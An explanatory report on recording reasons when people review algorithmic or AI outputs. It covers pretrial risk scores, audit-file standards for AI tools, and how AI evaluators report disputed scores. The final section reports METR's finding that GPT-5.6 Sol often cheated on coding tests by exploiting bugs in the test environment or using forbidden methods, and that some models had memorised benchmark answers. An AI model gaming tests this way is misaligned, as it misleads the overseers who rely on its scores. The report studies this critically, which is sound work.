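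The outcome also depended on the judge. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Albright cites other studies in which decision-makers responded to algorithms differently depending on the age or socioeconomic status of the person concerned. A researcher looking for such a pattern in Kentucky's overrides would want to know what each judge had seen in the defendant that the checklist did not capture.

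When a judge overruled a low score and gave "flight risk" as the reason, the record did not show whether the judge knew something the checklist had missed. The checklist already predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and it added points for having failed to appear before. The judge might have had new information, such as that the defendant had just sold his house, or might have been counting the same missed court date a second time.

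A judge might also have accepted that a defendant was at moderate risk but thought that moderate risk called for money bail. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. It apparently wanted judges to be more lenient. A reviewer who overrules a model should record whether they disagree with its assessment or with the policy for acting on it, because an office would respond to the first by correcting the tool and to the second by discussing its policy.

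#### Blame and effort

Albright explains the change with a model of what each choice costs the judge. Requiring money is costly if the defendant stays in jail as a result. Releasing the defendant without it is costly if he then misses court or the police arrest him again, because the public will blame the judge. The judge requires money if

chance of jail × cost of jailing someone < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct.

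A judge who follows the recommendation can point to the legislature, which reduces the blame. Albright concludes that this is why judges became more lenient. To isolate the effect, she accounted for officials not always having discussed risk levels with judges before June 2011. She estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

However, the duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants. It added a little effort to the left side of the inequality. Suppose the left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the right side is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the judge requires money. If the recommendation cuts the blame from 12 to 9, the right side falls to 0.9 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge also releases him if the blame stays at 12 but the effort of explaining adds 0.3 to the left side,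 raising it to 1.3. Albright's data cannot separate the two effects. Saying two words on the phone takes so little effort that the blame probably mattered more, but where giving a reason takes several minutes, the effort could matter too.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Suppose a language model reads 100 repair requests from council tenants and marks each one urgent or not urgent. Ten of the marks are wrong. A housing officer reads every request and doubts the model's mark in 15 cases. She is right about eight and wrong about seven, and she misses the other two errors.

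If she doesn't have to give reasons, she changes all 15 marks. She corrects eight errors but makes seven correct marks wrong. That leaves nine wrong marks, only one fewer than if nobody had reviewed the model's work.

Suppose the council now requires a written reason for each change, and each reason takes her four minutes. Changing all 15 marks would take an extra hour, while accepting them would take no extra time. She decides that five of her doubts are not worth the trouble, and the result depends on which five she drops.

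| | No reasons required | Drops five mistaken doubts | Drops four sound doubts and one mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks she changes | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Good marks she spoils | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong marks at the end | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| Minutes spent on reasons | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The middle column shows what the council hopes for, and it fits Goodwin's result. The officer starts to write a reason, finds she has none, and leaves the mark alone. The right-hand column could happen if her best doubts took the longest to explain. For instance, a tenant may report a damp patch that matters only because it is above the fuse box, and the officer would have to confirm that location from an earlier repair. In that column, the council ends up with more wrong marks than if it had used the model's.

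In general, the rule improves the result if more than half of the doubts it suppresses are mistaken. A council cannot know this in advance and could not learn it from its own statistics. In both columns the officer changes 10% of the marks, which is also the model's error rate, so a manager who compared the two rates would see no problem. The notes would not help either, because she wrote none for the doubts she dropped, so a tenant whose urgent repair went to the back of the queue would find no sign in the file that anyone had hesitated.

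Agreeing with the model can be safer for the officer as well as quicker. If she accepts a wrong mark, she can blame the model, as Kentucky's judges could blame the legislature. But she alone would be responsible for a wrong change, and her written reason for it would be on record.

### Reasons for agreeing

The simplest remedy is to require the same note whether the reviewer accepts or changes the model's mark. At four minutes each, 100 notes would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is probably more time than the model saves. One-minute notes would take 1 hour and 40 minutes and would still add the same time to either choice.

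A note on agreement is useful only if it gives the fact that decided the matter. If the officer writes "Not urgent, the tenant says the other toilet works", a supervisor can see that the officer found a reason in the request and can check it. Writing "Agree" takes two seconds and gives the supervisor nothing to check. If the model explains each mark, the officer could also copy its explanation, and the council would then have 100 notes but know no more about what the officer had read.

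The council could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases. Suppose the software picks 20 of the 100 requests and flags each one only after the officer has entered her decision on it. She spends 80 minutes writing 20 full reasons, and she cannot reduce the number by agreeing with the model more often. If she knew beforehand which requests were picked, she could read those 20 carefully and skim the rest.

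A sample can show a manager how well the officer reviews, but it is much less useful to a tenant, because four out of five files will contain no reason. On average, it would cover only three of the officer's 15 changes. The council could require reasons for every change and for a fifth of the agreements, but writing them would then take her an average of 48 seconds per agreement and four minutes per change, so most of the pressure to agree would remain.

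### Recording a view before seeing the output

Another remedy is to have reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the model's. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that requires this when reviewers and a language model evaluate the same document, such as a research paper. The software then shows the two evaluations side by side and highlights the differences, and reviewers can flag mistakes in the model's reasoning and explain them. The design is meant to prevent over-reliance on AI, but Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on only one research paper and did not test whether reviewers judge better with it.

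In the council example, the officer would read each request and enter her own mark before the software showed her the model's. At half a minute each, that takes 50 minutes for the 100 requests. The software can then list the 15 cases where she and the model differ. If she switches to the model's mark in five of them, those files show that she first marked the request urgent and then accepted "not urgent". A supervisor can open those five files to check whether she is dropping sound doubts.

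The council could then require a reason wherever the two marks differ, whichever one she finally chooses. Writing reasons for the 15 cases would take an hour, and accepting the model's mark would take her as long as keeping her own. She could still avoid writing by guessing the mark the model usually gives and entering it as her own. Over many cases, a supervisor might notice that her first marks matched the model's unusually often, including where the model was wrong.

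The main objection to recording a view first is that it means doing the work without the model's help. This matters little for repair requests, which the officer has to read anyway, but far more for a 50-page asylum transcript, where the summary is supposed to save time. Rather than write her own summary, a caseworker could read the transcript, note two or three facts she expects the claim to depend on, and then check whether the model's summary includes them. She would need to read the whole transcript to do this well, but the Home Office already requires that.

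People may also become attached to what they wrote first. An officer who has entered "urgent" may defend it even after the model's explanation has pointed her to a line she overlooked. The side-by-side comparison could make this worse if she feels that switching would look careless. A supervisor should therefore not count switches as mistakes, because the model has helped an officer who says she switched after seeing a line she had overlooked.

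### Reasons made up afterwards

A more basic objection is that written reasons may not be the real ones. People often decide quickly and look for a justification when asked, and they need not be lying. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had made their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. For example, a pilot who acted on a false fire warning might honestly recall a high temperature that no gauge had shown.

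The objection is weaker against the argument that having to give reasons discourages people from making unjustified changes. If the housing officer wants to change a mark on a hunch, looks for a justification and finds that the request contradicts it, she will leave the mark alone. The council gets a better decision, even though any reason she gave would not have described how the hunch arose. Goodwin's participants may have benefited in the same way.

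The reasons people give may be an unreliable record of why they overruled a model, but a supervisor can still check a specific reason. Suppose an officer overrules the model by marking a request as not urgent and writes, "Tenant says the heating is back on." If the tenant's message doesn't mention this, the officer may have confused the request with another or invented the reason. The supervisor can't tell which, but can reopen the case.

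Writing the reason promptly should help, since the officer has less time to forget what she saw or to learn how things turned out. The software can record when she saved the note and prevent her from changing it unnoticed. Even with both steps, she could still decide first and think of a justification a minute later.

A newer difficulty is that an officer can ask a language model to justify her change and paste in the answer. The explanation may be accurate and specific, and quote the right part of the tenant's message, without showing what she considered. If the council has also kept the mark she entered before seeing the model's output, a supervisor at least knows what she thought at that point, whoever wrote the later explanation.

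## Financial audit files and the outside reader they are written for

Company auditors must write their files for a more demanding reader than the housing officer's supervisor. Auditing standards require a file that another experienced auditor, with no earlier connection to the audit, can understand. Auditors must therefore record evidence, judgements and dates that are often missing from asylum, police and hospital files. But they may throw away old drafts, and UK guidance sometimes lets them use an AI drafting tool without mentioning it in the file.

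### How a file comes together

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious errors. The audit file contains the evidence for that opinion, mostly as working papers. Suppose a junior auditor compares 30 invoices with delivery records and finds one sale recorded in the wrong year. In her working paper, she lists the invoice numbers, describes the error and explains why she thinks it is the only one.

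A senior auditor reads the paper and writes queries, such as "How do you know this was a one-off?" Auditors call these review notes or review points, and the second name avoids confusion with a reviewer's note on a model's output. The junior does more work or rewrites the paper, and the senior marks the point as cleared. The team assembles the final file after the partner in charge signs the audit report.

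Firms often delete cleared review points before they close the file. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, publishes the British version of the international standard on audit files. That standard, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and "notes that reflect incomplete or preliminary thinking", though it does not mention review points by name.

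Deleting a point does little harm if the finished paper answers it. If the junior tested 20 more invoices because of the senior's question, the paper should list them and say why the junior chose them. But if the junior replied "discussed, fine" and the senior cleared the point, deleting it removes the only sign that anyone had doubts. The main argument for deletion is that a lawyer suing the firm could quote a half-formed query as if it were a finding.

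### The experienced auditor

ISA 230 defines the outside reader as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing standards and the company's industry. This person may work for the firm or for someone else, such as a regulator. The file must enable them to understand three things:

- what tests the auditor did, when, and how extensive they were
- what the tests showed and what evidence the auditor obtained
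- what significant matters came up, what the auditor concluded, and which significant judgements led there.

The auditor can clarify the file in conversation, but a spoken explanation alone is not adequate support for a conclusion.

An audit file can be brief and technical because its reader is a professional. A caseworker who wrote a note for "an experienced caseworker with no connection to the claim" would probably satisfy an inspector, but the claimant might still need a lawyer to explain it.

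An auditor must identify the items examined in each test so that someone else can find them. An auditor who samples shipping reports, for example, might record that she started at number 12345 and took every 125th. The auditor must also record who did the work and when they finished, as well as who reviewed it, when, and how much of it they reviewed. Reviewers don't have to sign every paper, but the file must show which work they reviewed. An outsider could see what the second law clerk had looked at if Judge Wingate's chambers had a similar rule.

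The standard does not require auditors to write down every judgement, which it calls neither necessary nor practicable. The more judgement a significant matter required, the more they should write about it. The standard also claims that writing down a significant judgement improves it. Goodwin's forecasting experiment offers limited support for that claim.

### Contradictory evidence and old drafts

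If an auditor has information that conflicts with her final conclusion on a significant matter, she must record how she dealt with the conflict. Suppose the finance director writes in an email that a large customer may not pay its debts. The auditor concludes that the customer will pay, because it has since paid most of what it owed. She must explain in the file why the email did not change her conclusion. She can discard her own first draft once she has replaced it, even if it also said that the customer might not pay.

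A model's output can be both a draft and a test result. Like a junior's early draft, it may be wrong, and the auditor will replace it with her own paper. If the model has searched a set of contracts for a particular clause, its output is also the result of a test, which the file must include. California requires police to keep the model's first draft whatever they do with it. An auditor has less need of that rule because an outside reader can usually go back to the same contracts, but only if the file identifies the contracts the model flagged and records what the auditor did about each.

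When an audit team runs the model more than once, the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) lets the team decide whether to document every run or only the last. Recording only the last is sensible if the first run failed because half the files had not uploaded. But suppose the first run flags 15 contracts and a second, with a reworded prompt, flags 12. The three dropped contracts may be evidence against the auditor's conclusion, and if the matter is significant, the rule on contradictory information seems to require an explanation. A team that records only its last run could unintentionally choose the result that gives it the least work.

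### What regulators say about AI tools

The FRC's 2025 guidance does not add requirements. It explains what firms might record to meet the existing standards, and divides the material between a central record and the file for each audit. The central record covers how the firm developed and tested the tool and how it trains staff to use it. For a tool that performs audit tests, the audit file should normally cover:

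- what the tool does and why the team used it
- the version of the tool and the model, unless the firm's software blocks all but the latest approved version
- any settings the team changed, and the data and prompts it entered
- how the team made sure that the data was complete and accurate
- how the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work.

The guidance calls for less documentation when a tool only helps with other tasks, such as writing the first draft of a working paper. The team may not need to mention such a tool if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about it. This exception could cover a lot of AI use. CalCPA, a California accountants' society, says staff at the American audit regulator found that firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research, including drafting memos.

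The FRC justifies the exception by arguing that too much documentation takes time away from better uses. That is a good argument where the model only tidied the grammar. It is much weaker if the model also wrote "no further exceptions noted" and the auditor signed the paper without checking that this was true, which would be silent replacement.

The guidance also allows a team to document less about a research tool if it checks all the outputs against the sources they cite. This check would catch an invented fact but not an omission.

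The web version of this guidance carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result. Few organisations state so plainly that nobody has checked a model's output, and readers know to consult the PDF if a detail matters.

#### The 2026 guidance

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agents, which can carry out several steps without a person directing each one. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance itself, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), lists omissions as one of five kinds of faulty output and works through two invented examples that involve very different amounts of human checking.

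In one example, a model summarises a company's board minutes. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She records that she used the tool and how its output affected her further work.

In the other example, a model reads a company's sales contracts for signs, such as refund terms, that the company may have misreported its revenue. Software turns these signs into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a set score. Nobody checks the model's work contract by contract. The auditor records which contracts the tool selected, the signs of risk in each and the tests she did. The example doesn't require her to record anything about individual contracts the tool did not select, though she must stay alert for hints that they are riskier than expected.

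Auditors have always tested samples because they aim for reasonable assurance rather than certainty. A model that reads every contract imperfectly may help them find more errors than their usual way of choosing a sample. The FRC therefore accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a serious error. To make that comparison, a firm must know how often the model misses things. Testing before release gives an average, which may be too optimistic for a client with unusual contracts.

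#### The United States

American auditors have less official guidance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the US, has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to an article by the audit software company Fieldguide. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 board member Christina Ho called for clear principles on documentation.

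Audit firms have asked for guidance too, but some also want inspectors to pay less attention to paperwork. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* quotes a May 2026 letter in which the firm RSM urged the board to look at whether auditors showed sound judgement and not just at "documentation formalities". RSM has a point about lapses such as missing signatures, but an inspector who arrives a year later must assess an auditor's judgement almost entirely from the file.

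Professional bodies have started to issue guidance on AI. In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, published a practice aid on AI use by both companies and their auditors (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). The board that writes the international auditing standards published the first of four guides on AI tools in November. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), this first guide adds no requirements, and the guide on using AI during an audit should follow in 2027.

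### Four hundred leases

Suppose an auditor is checking how much a retailer owes on its shop leases. Some leases let the retailer extend, and if it is reasonably certain to do so, it must count the rent for the extra years as part of what it owes. A model reads 400 leases and flags 12 where the retailer seems to have left out that rent.

The auditor agrees with nine of the flags and dismisses three. In lease 88, the option has expired. In lease 141, the retailer has already told the landlord that it is leaving. In lease 305, the model mistook the landlord's option for the tenant's. She then reads some of the leases the model did not flag and finds that it missed an option in a separate letter attached to lease 212.

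She concludes that the retailer should correct ten leases (12 − 3 + 1). If the working paper lists only those ten, it looks the same as if the model had flagged ten and she had agreed with them all. An outside reader could not tell that she had rejected a quarter of the model's flags or that the model had missed one lease.

How much the missed lease matters depends on how many unflagged leases she read. There were 388. If she read them all, the model missed one option and she has found it. If she read a random sample of 40, one miss suggests about ten among all the unflagged leases:

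1/40 × 388 ≈ 9.7

One miss is too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50. The sentence "I found one further lease" is true at either end of that range, but at the high end the retailer's accounts may contain as many uncorrected errors as corrected ones.

Suppose she read 40 leases. She has to find out why the model missed lease 212. She searches the other unflagged leases for attached letters, finds 23, and reads them all without finding another option. An outside reader can then see that she followed up on the likely cause, although the model may have missed other options for a different reason.

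Dismissed flags can point to further errors too. In an example from the FRC's 2025 guidance, a tool flags accounting entries because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, so they check similar entries the tool had not flagged and find that their descriptions are wrong. They record why they believe the problem goes no further. In the lease audit, the model mistook a landlord's option for a tenant's in lease 305. The auditor should likewise ask whether it made the opposite mistake elsewhere and so missed a tenant's option.

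To pass the outside-reader test, her file would need the following facts.

| What she records | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|
| The tool, model version, prompt and date of the run | What the model was looking for |
| The 400 lease numbers, and how she compared them with the retailer's rent payments | Whether the retailer had failed to hand over some leases |
| The 12 flagged leases | What the model contributed |
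| A reason and a document reference for each of the three dismissals | Whether she had grounds to reject the flags |
| The 40 unflagged leases she read, and how she chose them | Whether one miss means one error or about ten |
| Why the model missed lease 212, and the 23 leases she read as a result | Whether she dealt with the cause |
| The amount by which the ten leases change the retailer's debt, and whether it corrected its accounts | Whether the errors affect the audit opinion |
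| Who did the work and who reviewed which parts, with dates | Whether a second person looked at the dismissals, and whether this happened before the report |

The entries can be short. For lease 141 she might write: "Model flagged an option to extend to 2036. Not counted, because the retailer gave notice on 3 February (letter, C14)." A reader can open the letter and check the date. She doesn't need to explain the 325 unflagged leases one by one, because nobody claims to have read them, but the file should make clear that only the model has.

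### Deadlines and late additions

ISA 230 warns that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation written during it. It also sets a date after which auditors may not delete anything. The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, has the same general purpose. It includes a "reviewability standard" and covers information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions, but its deadline for deletions is much shorter.

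| | ISA (UK) 230 | AS 1215 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to assemble the file | 60 days from the date of the audit report | 14 days from the report's release |
| How long the firm keeps it | Ordinarily at least five years | Seven years |
| Deletion after assembly | Not allowed while the firm must keep the file | Not allowed while the firm must keep the file |
| Later additions | The auditor records who made and reviewed them, when and why | The auditor records who made them, when and why |

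The PCAOB cut its limit from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). According to the software company Hanzo's *Meeting the PCAOB's 14-Day Evidence Deadline*, the shorter limit applies to firms of every size for financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Some study material, such as Open Exam Prep's *Audit Documentation and Quality Management*, still gives 45 days, though it also covers the rules on deletion and later additions.

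Auditors are not supposed to use the assembly period to finish the audit. The British standard lets them sort papers, discard superseded ones and write up evidence that the team obtained and agreed on before the date of the report. According to Nexairi Mentis, an American team must also complete its tests and supervisory reviews before it releases the report. The British standard would still allow an auditor to wait until eight weeks after the report to write down her reasons for dismissing lease 141, if the team had agreed on them before the report's date. By then she may have forgotten whether she saw the retailer's letter before or after she decided.

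A long assembly period also gives dishonest auditors more time to alter the file. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the American change was partly meant to reduce this opportunity. A shorter deadline cannot stop someone from falsifying a paper before the deadline, or much later when an inspector asks for the file.

In July 2022 a British tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had misled Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspectors about two audits, including that of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in 2018. The staff had written minutes of meetings after the audit and given them to the inspectors as records made at the time. Even if such minutes were accurate, an inspector could not learn from them what the auditors had recorded before signing the report.

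Auditors can honestly add to a file after an inspection has begun. For example, ISA 230 allows them to clarify a paper after an inspector's comments, as long as the file shows the reason, the date and the people involved. Suppose an inspector asks in October why the auditor dismissed lease 141. If the auditor wrote her note in March, before the report, it is good evidence that she knew about the letter then. A note written and dated in October can direct the inspector to the letter, but it can't prove that the auditor had read it in March. If she writes the note in October and dates it March, she has falsified the file.

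A language model could also have written the reasons, so an inspector learns more from when the software saved a note than from how well the note reads. The team should also save the model's output on the day of the run, because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the team assembles the audit file. Hanzo warns that evidence from software that keeps changing is the hardest to preserve before a short deadline.

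## How evaluators of AI models report contested judgements

Organisations that test AI models can publish how much a result depends on a disputed judgement, whereas an auditor gives one opinion on a company's accounts and keeps most of the doubts behind it in a private file. For example, in June 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, and METR said that none was robust.

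### How a test run gets its score

In a typical coding test, a model works on a task, sometimes for hours. The software saves a transcript of what the model wrote and did, and an automatic grader scores the result. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real fault in a program. The grader runs two groups of tests on the model's repair. One group fails on the original program and should pass if the repair works, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The repair must pass all the tests, which the model cannot see.

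When no program can check the answer, evaluators often have another model grade it. People then read some of the transcripts, though there are usually far too many to read them all. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a related task, Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

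A person who reads a transcript may override the grader, and a second person may disagree. For example, a model might be asked to make a program faster, and the grader passes its work because the program now takes half the time. One reviewer calls it cheating because the model saved the results of earlier calculations and reused them. Another replies that the instructions allowed this and that many programmers would do the same. If the evaluator records only "failed", nobody can later tell that the reviewers disagreed. A review note could say: "The grader passed this. The model reused saved results, which the instructions do not forbid. One of two reviewers thinks it cheated. We scored it as a failure under our rule for doubtful cases."

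### One model, three time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

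Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates the task length at which it reaches 50%.

METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

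| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example with fewer tasks helps explain the gaps. In it, a model makes ten attempts at each task length and cheats more often on the longer tasks.

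| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating is a failure | If discarded | If a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 2.5 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, that length is about 8 hours. Both figures are based on the assumption that the rate falls by equal steps each time the task length grows by the same factor. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the rate never drops below 80%, so the 50% point is beyond the longest task and the evaluator can only guess where.

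The 8-hour estimate depends heavily on the three attempts that remain at 16 hours, one of which succeeded. If two had succeeded, the success rate would never have fallen to 50%. METR had a worse version of the problem, because discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

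METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense from the point of view of a customer, who wants a working program rather than a trick. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts probably favours the model too, because it may cheat most on tasks it would otherwise fail.

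If METR had published only its standard result, readers would have seen 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40. That interval reflects chance variation but not the decision about cheating, and both other estimates lie outside it. Readers would have placed GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer does from that figure, without knowing that a different rule would have put it far ahead. Publishing only the highest figure would have been worse, because METR considers it well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

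METR's statement that none of the figures is robust is as important as the figures. Without it, a reader might take 71 hours as a sensible compromise, or assume that the true figure must lie between 11.3 and 270 hours. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. The conclusion relies partly on the developer's figures, though it does not depend on how METR scores cheating.

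The three estimates also assume that the list of cheating attempts is correct. METR says the result depends on how it detected and scored cheating, and that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. The post describes a few attempts but does not give the total or the number that were doubtful. A fourth estimate that counted only the clear cases as failures would show how much the doubtful ones affected the result.

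### OpenAI's audit of a coding test

Reviewers may also have to judge whether the test itself is sound. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports its findings on whether the models or the benchmark's problems were at fault.

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently. When one of them flagged a fault, another team checked it. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%) and recorded them by type.

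| Type of fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on details of how the programmer writes the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the problem description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

For one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention. A programmer who repaired the fault but chose another name would fail. OpenAI prints the description, the relevant line of the test and the resulting error, so any programmer can check the finding. For another problem, the description covers one fault, but the tests also require repairs to two others.

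OpenAI gives this kind of evidence for only a few of the 82 problems and does not report how often the engineers disagreed. Experts had certainly judged these problems differently before. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. If those experts had written down why they accepted the "get_annotation" problem, OpenAI could now tell whether they had overlooked the fault or thought it too small to matter.

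The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited problems that are faulty, but it is easy to misquote as the share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the audit did not cover the 362 problems outside the sample. It was also much better suited to finding tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because a test that accepts wrong answers would have helped o3 pass, and the problem would probably not have been in the sample.

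A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible, which suggested that some of the answers were in its training data. To test for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, from "none" to "strong", and another judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the model too much in the "strong" cases.

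People then read the "strong" examples that OpenAI published, and could have caught cases where the judge wrongly reported strong evidence. To find evidence the judge had missed, they would also have had to read transcripts it had rated "none", and the post does not mention anyone doing so.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks too.

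### Claude's ratings of its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

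By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mint reports that Anthropic based the measurement on internal records, including Slack messages.

People could reasonably disagree about where AL3 ends and AL4 begins. For example, a researcher asks Claude to find out why a program slowed down. Claude finds the cause and writes a fix after she rejects its first two attempts. She may have been supervising Claude or closely directing it. If her only message about the task was "Claude fixed it", a rater would have to guess which.

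Such guesses could change the result considerably. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 ("leads") and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. If human raters moved an eighth of that 64% up a level, the share Claude leads would rise from 26% to 34%.

Neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions people checking the models' ratings. Business Today says Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Outsiders can read the definitions of the levels, but they cannot check the ratings without the internal messages and documents behind them.

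Anthropic could make the index more credible without publishing those messages. Several employees could rate a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the models' ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the employees agreed with the models and with each other. Readers also need to know whether the same model, with the same instructions, rated the work from both months. If a newer model that gives higher ratings rated the August work, some of the increase would come from the change of model.

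Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor the index. They would have access to internal data, so they could compare individual ratings with the messages they are based on.

### What evaluators publish and what they withhold

METR has already worked inside Anthropic to study a related question, whether the company's models are improving faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for more than eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data.

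METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

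Unlike in June, METR was willing to give a main conclusion. It said the rate had roughly doubled, but warned that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A range of estimates does not show what colleagues disagreed about, so a few sentences on the minority's view and reasons would help.

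Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

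Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what had caused the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is serious if rapid progress is itself dangerous, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so readers have good reason to want an outsider such as METR to say which cuts mattered.

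METR makes similar statements about other evaluations. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the four companies it covers withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the public version of METR's GPT-5 evaluation had left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the cuts had not affected the conclusions. Readers can learn from these statements that something is missing, but they must trust METR's opinion of how much it matters.

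OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

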